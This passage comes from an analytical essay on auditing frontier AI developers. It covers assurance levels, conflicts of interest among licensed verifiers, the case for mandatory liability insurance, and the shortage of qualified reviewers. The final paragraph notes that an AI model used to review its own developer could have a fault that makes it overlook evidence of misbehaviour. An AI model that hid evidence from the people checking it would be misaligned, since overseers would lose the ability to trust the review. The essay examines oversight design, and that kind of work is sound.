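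The four assurance levels describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

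Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best current practice and recommend it for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, but think the two highest levels are not yet feasible. METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust when it reviewed the company's risk reports, so those reviews were probably near the bottom of the scale.

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, so a model audited at a high level can still be unsafe. An auditor working at the first level might report a low risk, while one who could search the company's records might find a serious incident and report a high risk. The second audit would deserve more confidence. Buyers and courts could easily misread the level as a safety rating, so an audit report should state the level and the risk separately.

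Audit findings would also expire when an important assumption no longer held. For example, an auditor might accept a low estimate because only 50 employees can use a model. If the company released the model to the public the following week, the finding would expire. Under the Illinois law, the next audit might be almost a year away.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that can supervise the auditors and withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI developers or might do so, including METR and the testing company UL Solutions. These authors know the work well but might benefit from greater demand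 for it.

### Licensed verifiers and Weil's objection

Under a related proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers achieved them. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar who developed the idea, calls this a system of regulatory markets. Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than the companies do, that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that competing private verifiers could update their methods faster.

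Weil reports that by July 2026 Connecticut had approved a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Weil also describes a bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials.

Weil objects that developers would usually select and pay the verifiers. He compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because companies that issued securities could choose the agency most likely to give them a good rating. A verifier that wants a developer's business next year has a similar reason to be lenient, and more competition makes the problem worse.

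Shopping for a verifier is a problem even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers each have a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could approach them one after another would have this chance of getting at least one pass:

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approach would help, because the public could see the four failures as well as the pass. It would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient verifier at the start.

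Supporters reply that the government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgements, and if they had it, there would be less reason to use private verifiers. He may overstate the expertise needed, since a regulator could have a second verifier repeat a random sample of reviews and then investigate large differences. The regulator would need less expertise for this than for reviewing every model itself, though both verifiers could miss the same danger.

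### Putting an insurer's money behind the estimate

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for the harm they cause to others. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate a developer's risk accurately, because they would pay out more than expected if they underestimated it and lose the customer if they charged too much. They could also monitor the developer during the policy and refuse to continue the cover unless the developer fixed safety problems.

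For example, suppose a developer and its insurer agree that there is a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion claim. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the premium is:

1% × $2 billion = $20 million

If the true chance is 3% rather than 1%, the expected cost is $60 million a year, and the insurer loses $40 million a year on average. An auditor who accepted the same 1% estimate would still keep the fee.

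Weil supports his case with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but their customers still want safe products because a faulty product would usually hurt the customers themselves. An AI system can harm people who have never used it, so Weil expects customers to put less pressure on AI developers.

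### Missing loss data

Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any history of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. They could base a premium on how much computing power a developer used, how its models performed in tests and how widely it released them. They would charge more when they had little evidence, which would reward developers for being open.

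His examples show that insurers are willing to take such risks, but not that they estimate them accurately. Competition corrects underpricing quickly only when claims are frequent. In the example above, an insurer that charged for a 1% annual risk when the true risk was 3% would still have a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time its low price would attract customers from more careful insurers.

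The insurer also has to estimate its own risks, so mandatory insurance would move part of the problem from the developer to the insurer. Weil says the government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and enforce ordinary solvency rules, without judging which AI models are safe. But an insurer is solvent only if it has enough money to pay the claims it is likely to face, and a supervisor who can't judge the risk of a large AI claim can't really know whether the insurer could pay it. State commissioners can hire an actuary to examine a reserve, but the actuary would need the same knowledge of AI that Weil hoped the government could do without.

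### Losses larger than the insurer

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $500 billion, and the insurer has $5 billion:

expected harm = $500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million a year

insurer's expected loss = $5 billion ÷ 1,000 = $5 million a year

The insurer's own stake is only 1% of the expected harm, so it has little more reason than an auditor to study the catastrophe carefully. Weil acknowledges this and limits his argument to harms that private insurers can pay for. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any private fund could cover.

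For larger harms, he suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. The government could also cover part of the loss, as it does for terrorism. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and public officials would supervise the risks that premiums did not reflect. These additions may well be necessary, but they restore much of the expert public oversight that insurance was supposed to replace.

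Weil also expects insurers to reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, because better containment and monitoring to prevent small losses also help prevent large ones. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, since a similar failure could be part of a much worse incident. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a developer might go years without an ordinary claim that gave its insurer a reason to check the weapons filters.

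### Assigning auditors or paying them from a pool

Weil is right to object to letting developers hire their own reviewers, but insurance isn't the only solution. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate, without any insurer, after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. Brundage and colleagues, who include Weil, say researchers should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

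The Illinois Act already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. Legislators could extend this charge to cover audits and let the state choose the auditors. A developer with good reason to object, for example because an auditor had shares in a competitor, could ask for another.

An auditor paid from a pool wouldn't lose a client by giving an unwelcome opinion, but also wouldn't lose money by being wrong. A second AI reviewer could repeat some checks, such as whether a filter was running, but couldn't repeat the judgement that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. An insurer probably has a better incentive to be accurate about ordinary losses, but assigned auditors look more promising for catastrophes that would bankrupt the insurer, because their independence doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay the claims.

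### The shortage of reviewers

Any of these arrangements would need more qualified reviewers than seem to be available now. Few figures are public, but the first embedded assessments were very small. The one at Anthropic took a single evaluator three weeks. Two full-time evaluators for each of the three subjects that Charnock and colleagues recommend would together work about 300 weeks a year at one developer, 100 times as much as in the Anthropic pilot. Five developers would need 30 such evaluators, not counting specialists in chemical and biological weapons.

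The Illinois General Assembly requires audit firms to have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Many of these people probably gained that expertise at the companies they would be auditing. California's 12-month rule deals with this fairly sensibly, because it applies only to a person's former employer. Someone who left OpenAI last month could audit Anthropic, as long as she had no other tie likely to affect her judgement, such as shares in OpenAI.

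Several small organisations could also share an audit, each contributing its own specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Regulators can get technical help from the industry, but this makes them somewhat less independent. California must include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that advise on its criteria for verifiers, so some of the companies under review will help decide who is qualified to review them.

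Reviewers may try to make up for the shortage by using AI, as they did at OpenAI. If they use a model from the company they are reviewing, a fault that makes the model overlook evidence of misbehaviour could affect the review as well. They should at least use another company's model too, and check a sample of the results by hand.
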